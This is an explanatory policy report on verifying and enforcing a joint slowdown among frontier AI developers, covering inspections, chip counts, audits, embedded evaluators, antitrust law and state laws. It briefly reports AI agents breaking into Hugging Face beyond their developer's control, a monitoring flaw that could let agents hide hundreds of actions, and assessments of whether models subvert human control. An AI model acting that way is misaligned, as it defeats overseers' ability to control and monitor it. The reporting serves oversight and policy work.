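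In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options. The inspector inspects 25 per cent of the time, so the chance of catching a breach is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent, the level at which the developer is indifferent between cheating and complying. The developer cheats 5 per cent of the time, so the expected value of an inspection is 0.05 × 0.8 × $250 million, or $10 million, which equals its cost.

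Doubling the penalty in this game does not reduce cheating, because the inspector responds by inspecting half as often. The developer still cheats 5 per cent of the time. Cutting the cost of inspections to $5 million lowers that to 2.5 per cent. The inspector can also reduce cheating by committing to inspections in advance. If a treaty obliged it to inspect 30 per cent of the time, on dates the developer could not predict, the expected penalty would be $120 million and the developer would not cheat. Inspectors would then find nothing year after year, and somebody would probably propose cutting inspections to save money.

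### Chips and data centres

Counting chips is the simplest check on compute. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could compare the makers' sales records with the chips they find in data centres. The count gives an upper limit on how much training a developer could do, but it misses smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. Even a small error matters. Suppose inspectors miss 10 per cent of a developer's 100,000 chips. If each of the 10,000 missed chips performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work 40 per cent of the time, together they perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, somewhat more than outside estimates of what GPT-4 took to train. Hiding enough chips to train a model at today's frontier would be harder. Governments could begin with existing sales records, though they would have to decide who keeps a register of chips.

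A chip count doesn't show what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification for large-scale AI, some built into chips, some using separate equipment and some relying on people. Using several layers makes a breach harder to hide because a cheater has to get past all of them. If four independent methods each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a breach, together they would have a 76 per cent chance. The figure would be lower if one trick, such as using an undeclared building, defeated several methods at once.

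Some of the separate equipment would measure activity without reading the developer's data. Sensors on the power supply can show how hard chips are working, and taps on the network can show how much data the chips exchange. Heavy exchange suggests training, because thousands of chips training one model must constantly share results. But developers increasingly train models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks, which looks much more like serving customers than older kinds of training did.

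Another method on Baker and colleagues' list is to rerun part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and code it used between them. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training on trusted chips, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. If the developer falsified a tenth of the intervals, an inspector who repeated 20 would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false interval. The method cannot detect training runs that the developer did not declare. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector must be able to distinguish rounding errors from falsified results.

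Checks built into the chips could do some of this automatically. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a short digital fingerprint of the program and model it has run. If the developer alters the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. This could show that a declared workload was genuine without revealing the model to the inspector. The method cannot cover older chips that lack the feature, and a determined state with the chip in its own laboratory might extract the key. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already prove that their hardware and basic software are genuine, but a tamper-proof record of a whole training run is much further off. Baker and colleagues devote a full chapter to open problems.

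### Company reports and audits

A company can report what models it has, including unreleased ones. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while the best earlier model scored 54.8 per cent. Anthropic's report described the situation on 15 July, about a month before publication.

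Developers' reports on their unreleased models matter because released models alone can give a misleading picture of the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument very hard to maintain. But a company that wanted to cheat could leave a model out of its report, and readers would have no way of knowing.

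Audits test whether a company's evidence supports its claims. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. One problem was a survey of how staff used the models, which was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

METR had much better access for its review of the August report. It agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had also seen a private version of the report and other internal data, and according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it said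 that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A careful reader of the public report could not have discovered this. The review came out in November, nearly four months after the date it assessed, which is enough time for a developer to finish a large training run.

An agreement between rivals also needs audits that cover all of them. METR has tried this once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks for the risk that AI agents inside the companies would escape control. METR said that none of the four had removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Such audits are therefore feasible now, at least when companies volunteer and have not agreed to a limit that they might hide breaching.

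### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that instruments miss, such as a secret algorithm, a faked safety test or an order to keep a model out of a report. The chance that someone does depends heavily on how many people know. If 200 employees know about a breach and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent. With ten employees it is about 10 per cent. A company can lower the chance by telling fewer people, and fewer will need to know as AI takes over more of the research.

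Employees must also know whom to tell and believe that they will keep their jobs. Since January 2026, California has protected some AI safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, but many employees elsewhere have weaker protection. In October OpenAI fired three people who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the case will make other employees more careful about what they tell an inspector.

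### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator could in principle see the training runs, internal models, algorithms and safety work. In September 2026, Amodei called such evaluators the key step towards being able to verify promises to slow down. He wanted them to report incidents, examine the training process as well as finished models, and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors act for a government that can penalise the bank, while AI companies have so far chosen their own evaluators.

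Anthropic committed to the idea on 12 September, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. At the end of the month, companies that signed the White House Accord pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is looser because it does not require the companies to give them permanent access.

The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. One measure under discussion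 would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also prevent any one team from comparing two rivals that had promised each other to slow down.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can remove narrowly defined information, and METR can publicly object without revealing what was removed.

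OpenAI named four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The main arrangements at the two companies are as follows.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review the biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
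| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Over four months, assess whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice | May hold substantive talks only with approved staff unless OpenAI is involved |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Over six weeks from early December, judge OpenAI's own alignment tests | May not publish results about internal-only models |
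| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, though the terms were still unsettled. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The evaluator METR doesn't accept payment for its work, though developers give it free use of their models.

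OpenAI's assessors get valuable access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it is offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models at different stages of training, depending on what each assessment needs. But Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

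A gap in the assessors' assignments matters more for an agreement to slow down than the missing chat does. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The pilots also have known dates, so a company that wanted to break a limit could wait until the assessors had left. The pilots may still develop into a stronger check. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a longer assessment in early 2027, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators.

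The most informative findings published by late November 2026 came from work that began before the September pledges. Between 21 July and 11 August, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to test how it monitors its AI agents. The researchers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers had agreed not to reveal on their own whether OpenAI had removed anything. OpenAI said it had repaired its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the repairs.

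METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks and began separately from the embedded programme. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk even though Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for them. Leaving out that evidence would be a serious defect in a scientific paper, but it may be tolerable in an inspection. A rival that has agreed to a limit mainly needs to know whether the other company kept to it, and a trusted inspector can report that without publishing anyone's methods. The rival would still have to trust an inspector it may not have chosen.

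Time and staff are harder to find. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside team that investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent a total of six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work often contained errors or missed important details. Anthropic produces far more code and experimental results than the six METR staff there can read. Inspectors will therefore need help from AI, possibly from a model made by the company they are inspecting.

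### Missiles and germs

Inspection worked under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each told the other how many it had and where they were. Inspectors then checked the numbers and watched the missiles being destroyed. At first, each country could also make 20 short-notice visits a year. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for 13 years. The factory still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the inspectors measured and sometimes X-rayed what left the factory. By mid-1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

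Inspectors checked the original missiles very well, but inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, as the two sides had agreed. No inspectors were in place in 2014, when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian medical research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

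Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, finally exposed the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts denied everything and kept them away from some of the equipment. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, about 17 years after the convention took effect. Tens of thousands of people had worked in it, which suggests that the calculation assuming 200 independent whistleblowers may be misleading. Most knew only their own part of the work, and they could have been killed for informing a foreign government.

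AI chips, like missiles, come from a few factories, and inspectors can count them. But the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, just as a fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon. Counting chips alone would therefore miss much of what an AI treaty would need to limit. The germ programme also suggests that inspectors learn much more from a visit if an insider has told them what to look for.

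Inspectors of AI developers would also have far less time than nuclear weapons inspectors had. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of nuclear weapons, so inspectors could wait a year between visits. A frontier training run may take only three months, and the model it produces can immediately start helping with the next one. Inspectors who visited once a year could arrive after three such runs had finished.

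## When a joint slowdown counts as a cartel

Even if inspectors could catch every breach, American antitrust law may forbid the leading developers to agree on a slower pace. If they agreed to release better models later than competition would lead them to, the agreement would look a lot like the cartels that Green and Porter studied, and much the same conditions sustain both.

### What section 1 forbids

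Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must show that separate companies made an agreement and that the agreement was unreasonable. A company that slows its AI development on its own does not break section 1, even if it hopes others will follow, because it has not made an agreement with them.

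Courts condemn some agreements between competitors "per se", meaning without considering any justification. Price fixing is the best-known example, and agreements to limit output are another. For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

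A pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might well treat it as a limit on output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that such limits are ordinarily illegal per se. The Court instead applied the rule of reason because college teams cannot play a season without agreeing on some rules, though the NCAA still lost. AI developers would struggle to use this exception because each can build a model without the others' help.

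The rule of reason might not protect a pause either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that price competition would endanger the public by producing cheap and careless designs. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Defendants may argue that their agreement makes competition work better, but not that competition is harmful in their industry, because Congress has already decided otherwise.

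The main argument for pacing AI, that competition makes developers careless, has the same form as the engineers' argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing. But people who drive over a badly designed bridge didn't hire the engineer either, so the cases differ mainly in scale. Developers would do better to argue that customers want safe models but cannot judge safety themselves, so a shared test helps them choose. That is a reasonable argument for a common safety test, though it only weakly supports a shared limit on the pace of development.

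A company that loses a private antitrust case pays three times the damage. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that a one-year slowdown made the service worth 10 per cent less. The loss is $240 million, so the award would be $720 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one defendant. Violating section 1 is also a crime, although prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for clear cases such as secret price fixing.

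This legal risk makes an agreement harder to keep. Without it, restraint in the repeated game requires δ, the weight a developer gives to the next round, to be at least 0.5. If holding back together also brings each developer an expected legal cost of *c* per round, δ must be at least (2 + *c*)/4, which is 0.75 when *c* = 1. When *c* = 2, the developers gain nothing by holding back, so they race.

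### The better the pact, the greater the risk

Felstead applies the law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger.

If each developer decided for itself whether to stop, the legal risk would be low, but they would be unlikely to all stop. A formal agreement would be more reliable but much more likely to be illegal. An intermediate option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but a failed test at one company would still halt work at another, as a court would expect if the two had an agreement.

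Felstead points out that features such as firm commitments, monitoring and penalties for breaches make a pact to slow down last, but they would also prove in court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be safer legally, but each side could interpret it to suit itself.

Even a conditional public promise carries some legal risk. In 2004 Valassis, an American company that printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a public call that it would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival left its customers alone. The FTC treated the call as an invitation to collude, under a different law, which applies even if the rival never accepts. Anthropic's statements that it would slow down if others verifiably did the same have a similar structure, though their purpose is very different and no authority has accused the company of breaking the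 law with them.

### From the July letter to the request for a waiver

In July 2026 senior staff at several major AI developers signed a public statement about slowing AI development. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the signatories said that competitive pressure was too strong for any company to slow down alone, and called on governments to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. American courts generally protect such requests to government from antitrust law, even when competitors make them together.

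Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because progress had sped up over the summer and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for one. The models of that time could not seriously deceive people or act independently, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the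 danger. Pacing would allow training to continue, but companies would take long enough to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each developer would admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The law firm Holland & Knight gives an example of how the limits might work, in which a model that could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer developed it further. The firm says Amodei also suggested limiting training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

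Embedded evaluators raise few antitrust problems, because each company can admit them without consulting its rivals. Limits on progress raise more, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

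Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei that day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he compared this to airlines helping one another with safety.

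Altman was probably right about evaluators and about sharing information on dangers. If he also meant limits on the speed of development, most antitrust lawyers would probably have seen a legal risk in saying so.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI under a new name) in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs each pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They ask for triple damages, a court order against the agreement and a jury trial.

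According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own public statements. It contains no leaked emails or minutes of secret meetings. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they might be breaking the law, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They also cite the July statement to argue that the talks had begun months before.

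The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if the largest companies set the safety rules through private deals. He and Amodei both fear an AI that nobody controls, but Rowley trusts competition and public authorities to prevent it.

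To reach trial, the plaintiffs first need facts that make an agreement plausible. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. The plaintiffs have somewhat more, since the executives publicly endorsed one another, but people can share an opinion without promising each other anything. The most definite commitment Altman made on 12 September was to admit evaluators, and the replies quoted in the press contain no limit on the pace of development, no date and no penalty for deviating. Asking for a waiver is also weak evidence of guilt, because careful companies ask about conduct that turns out to be legal.

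The weeks of private work that Lehane mentioned may matter more. If the judge lets the case go forward, the plaintiffs can demand documents showing what the companies discussed. They would still have to show that subscribers got worse models because of an agreement. OpenAI did slow down after the Hugging Face attack, but it had just lost control of its agents, which gave it reason to slow down even without an agreement.

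The rulings reported so far concern procedure. SpaceXAI tried to split its part of the case from the rest and to invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator, not a court, decides a dispute. On 27 October the plaintiffs urged the judge to refuse (Koenig, 2026). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. That decision does not establish that the companies agreed on anything, or that such an agreement would be illegal.

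The same companies accused of illegally slowing down are also being sued for going ahead. On 12 November four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a California state court, seeking an order that would stop them from developing or releasing new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computers. If the nonprofits won, the companies' joint halt would not be a conspiracy, because a court would have ordered it.

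### The carmakers who agreed not to do better

Antitrust authorities have good reason to distrust competitors who cooperate on safety or the environment. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. Modern diesel cars inject a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides, and a larger tank lets a car use more of it or go further between refills. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and the distance between refills, and exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use.

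The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required. Because of the agreement, each company knew the others would not use it to win customers, so none had to make the effort. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million by reporting the cartel. The Commission reduced the other fines because it had never before punished a cartel that concerned only technical development. It also told the companies that some of their cooperation was acceptable, such as standardising the opening through which drivers refill the tank.

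The American government had brought a similar case in 1969. It accused the country's large carmakers of having agreed since the 1950s not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting to any such agreement.

The European case against the carmakers is relevant to AI despite an important difference, which is that the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, while AI developers would be holding back one that may endanger it. AI developers who meet to discuss safety could also agree, openly or not, that nobody needs to do more than a certain set of tests. Customers and regulators would see a common standard, and no company would have reason to improve on it. A safety agreement is therefore less suspect if it sets a minimum and leaves every developer free to do more.

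A standard can also keep competitors out. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed the annual meeting of the association behind a widely used safety code with 230 new members to vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies in 1988. The plastic may have carried some real fire risk, but the steel makers had chosen the new members for their loyalty to steel. Large AI companies could similarly write a safety test that only they can afford to pass.

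### How competitors can cooperate legally

Developers have several legal ways to work together, but most of them cover safety work and leave out the speed of development.

| Route | What it could cover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow safety standards and warnings | Common tests, incident reports, flaws in models, methods of defence | Speed of development and release dates |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | Agreements that restrict output |
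| Business review letter | One proposed project, described in detail | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
| New agency guidelines | Types of cooperation the agencies would usually accept | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
| Exemption by statute | Whatever Congress chooses, including a slowdown | Congress must pass it, and it has no force abroad |

The model for sharing warnings comes from computer security. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually exchange technical details of cyber threats without antitrust trouble, and Congress created an antitrust exemption for such exchanges the next year. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the 2014 statement dealt with information such as attack signatures, not prices, output or business plans. AI developers could follow this model when they warn one another about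 a dangerous flaw or a new kind of misuse. Discussions of release dates, investment in training or the pace of innovation are different because they concern how hard the developers compete.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research more protection. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in time risk paying only actual damages instead of triple. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tested each other's models in 2025 but included only models already on sale, and Felstead suggests fear of regulators may have been one reason for that limit. The act would not protect a pause, because it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress allow such restrictions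 when they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and remain open to review.

In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. The procedure can be slow, but during the pandemic in 2020 the antitrust agencies promised answers within seven days for public health projects. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. Perfil reports that none had asked for one by then.

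General guidelines would help companies that don't want to submit every project for review. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into new ones, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described that work as still in progress in July. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reports that the government is also considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI.

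New guidelines might still do little to protect a joint slowdown. In its comments to the inquiry, the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, welcomed cooperation in AI but said the central question was whether that cooperation would reduce consumer welfare, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A joint slowdown is meant to limit the pace of progress, which is very close to suppressing innovation.

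Letters and guidelines also do not stop a subscriber or a state from suing, as Buist v. Anthropic illustrates. They explain what federal officials will do, and judges may find them persuasive, but only Congress could block such suits, and its exemption would have to override state antitrust law as well. The EU and Britain could still apply their own rules to companies that sell there.

### Who wants an exemption, and who calls it a shield

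Some people think the developers are asking for a licence to form a cartel. Three days after Amodei's essay, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the largest companies want rules that keep newcomers out and permission to stop competing among themselves. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", though it also suggests how to organise safety talks. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worry about helping the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

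The developers' self-interest gives officials reason to ask exactly what an exemption would permit, even if they are right about the danger. Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver covering some conversations. By 7 October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) was reporting that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

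Others see no need for special treatment. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that companies can make their products safe without coordinating, and that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says developers have more room for joint safety work than one might think from the argument over a waiver.

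The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another rejected the idea that existing law could simply weigh safety against lost competition, because *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* arguably forbids it and the agencies lack the expertise to do so. A third preferred regulation in advance because the major developers had shown that their incentives do not favour safety.

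Felstead and Holland & Knight are more sympathetic to legal protection for safety work, often called a safe harbour. Felstead worries that a company's lawyers may advise against even useful and probably legal cooperation because defending it could take years, though he does not want to exempt AI companies from antitrust law in general. Some senators evidently saw a need as well. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported their attempt in September.

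Much of this disagreement comes from using "safety cooperation" for very different things. Kanter and most of the panel are convincing about shared tests and warnings, which need at most some reassurance from the agencies. Their case is much weaker for a binding limit on development speed. Existing law covers such a limit, but would probably forbid it. In Gan's model, a common rule on speed improves safety far more than extra safety work does, so shared tests and warnings may be less useful than a limit on speed, even though they are easier to defend in court.

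An exemption would let developers agree on a common rule, but the rule could still be a poor one. Fudenberg and Koh showed that the agreement two firms like best may be riskier than the one the public would want, and the carmakers showed that firms can be content to do no more than a shared minimum. If the law required developers to stop at specified levels of danger, they would not need to agree with one another. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. By November, Amodei was also proposing legislation.

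## Binding rules and penalties inside one country

Developers who say they cannot slow down alone usually argue that their rivals would carry on. A law that limits all of them removes that reason, because a company that obeys does not fall behind others that must obey too. But the penalty for breaking the law has to outweigh the gain.

### How a penalty changes the choice

A law against racing reduces the payoff from racing in the table by the expected penalty *X*, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If its rival holds back, a developer gets 5 − *X* by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 − *X* by racing and 0 by holding back. Once *X* is above 2, holding back has the higher payoff in both cases. A developer then complies even if it doubts that its rival will, so compliance doesn't depend on the patience or threats that sustain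 a private agreement.

A penalty that is too small can leave a company that complies worse off than no penalty at all. If the penalty *X* is between 1 and 2, a developer does best by racing when its rival holds back and by holding back when its rival races. In the stable outcome, one races and the other complies and gets a payoff of 0. Without the law, both would have raced and each would have got 1. If *X* is below 1, both race and treat the fines as a cost of doing business.

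Coverage matters just as much. If the law binds A but not B, B still races, and A gets 0 for obeying. A common rule therefore needs to cover every frontier developer, with a good chance of detecting a breach and a penalty that outweighs the gain from breaking the rule.

### What the existing laws require

The main laws, and the voluntary accord that the White House arranged in September 2026, compare as follows.

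| Rule | Who it covers | How a breach might come to light | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above about 10²⁵ training operations | Company documents, incident reports, tests by the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
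| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Published safety plans, incident reports to the state | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Auditors whom each company chooses | None |

Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which adds independent audits from 2028. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls the three state laws transparency laws and says that Anthropic helped to pass them. He wrote there in June 2026 that another year or two of progress would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is right, the first Illinois audits may come too late for the models that most need them.

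None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a developer can obey all of them and still race. They mostly require companies to assess risks, publish their plans and report accidents. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety plan, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable for as long as it remains in the plan. But the company writes the plan and may weaken it, provided that it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Such a law would have required Anthropic to explain why it replaced its pause commitment in February 2026, but would not have prevented the change.

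These rules cover models that companies sell better than work that stays inside a company. The EU's act generally excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. California requires large developers to report on the catastrophic risks of using models internally, but a developer counts as large only if its revenue is over $500 million. A well-funded laboratory with no customers would therefore escape the heaviest duties, even though it could be further ahead than outsiders knew.

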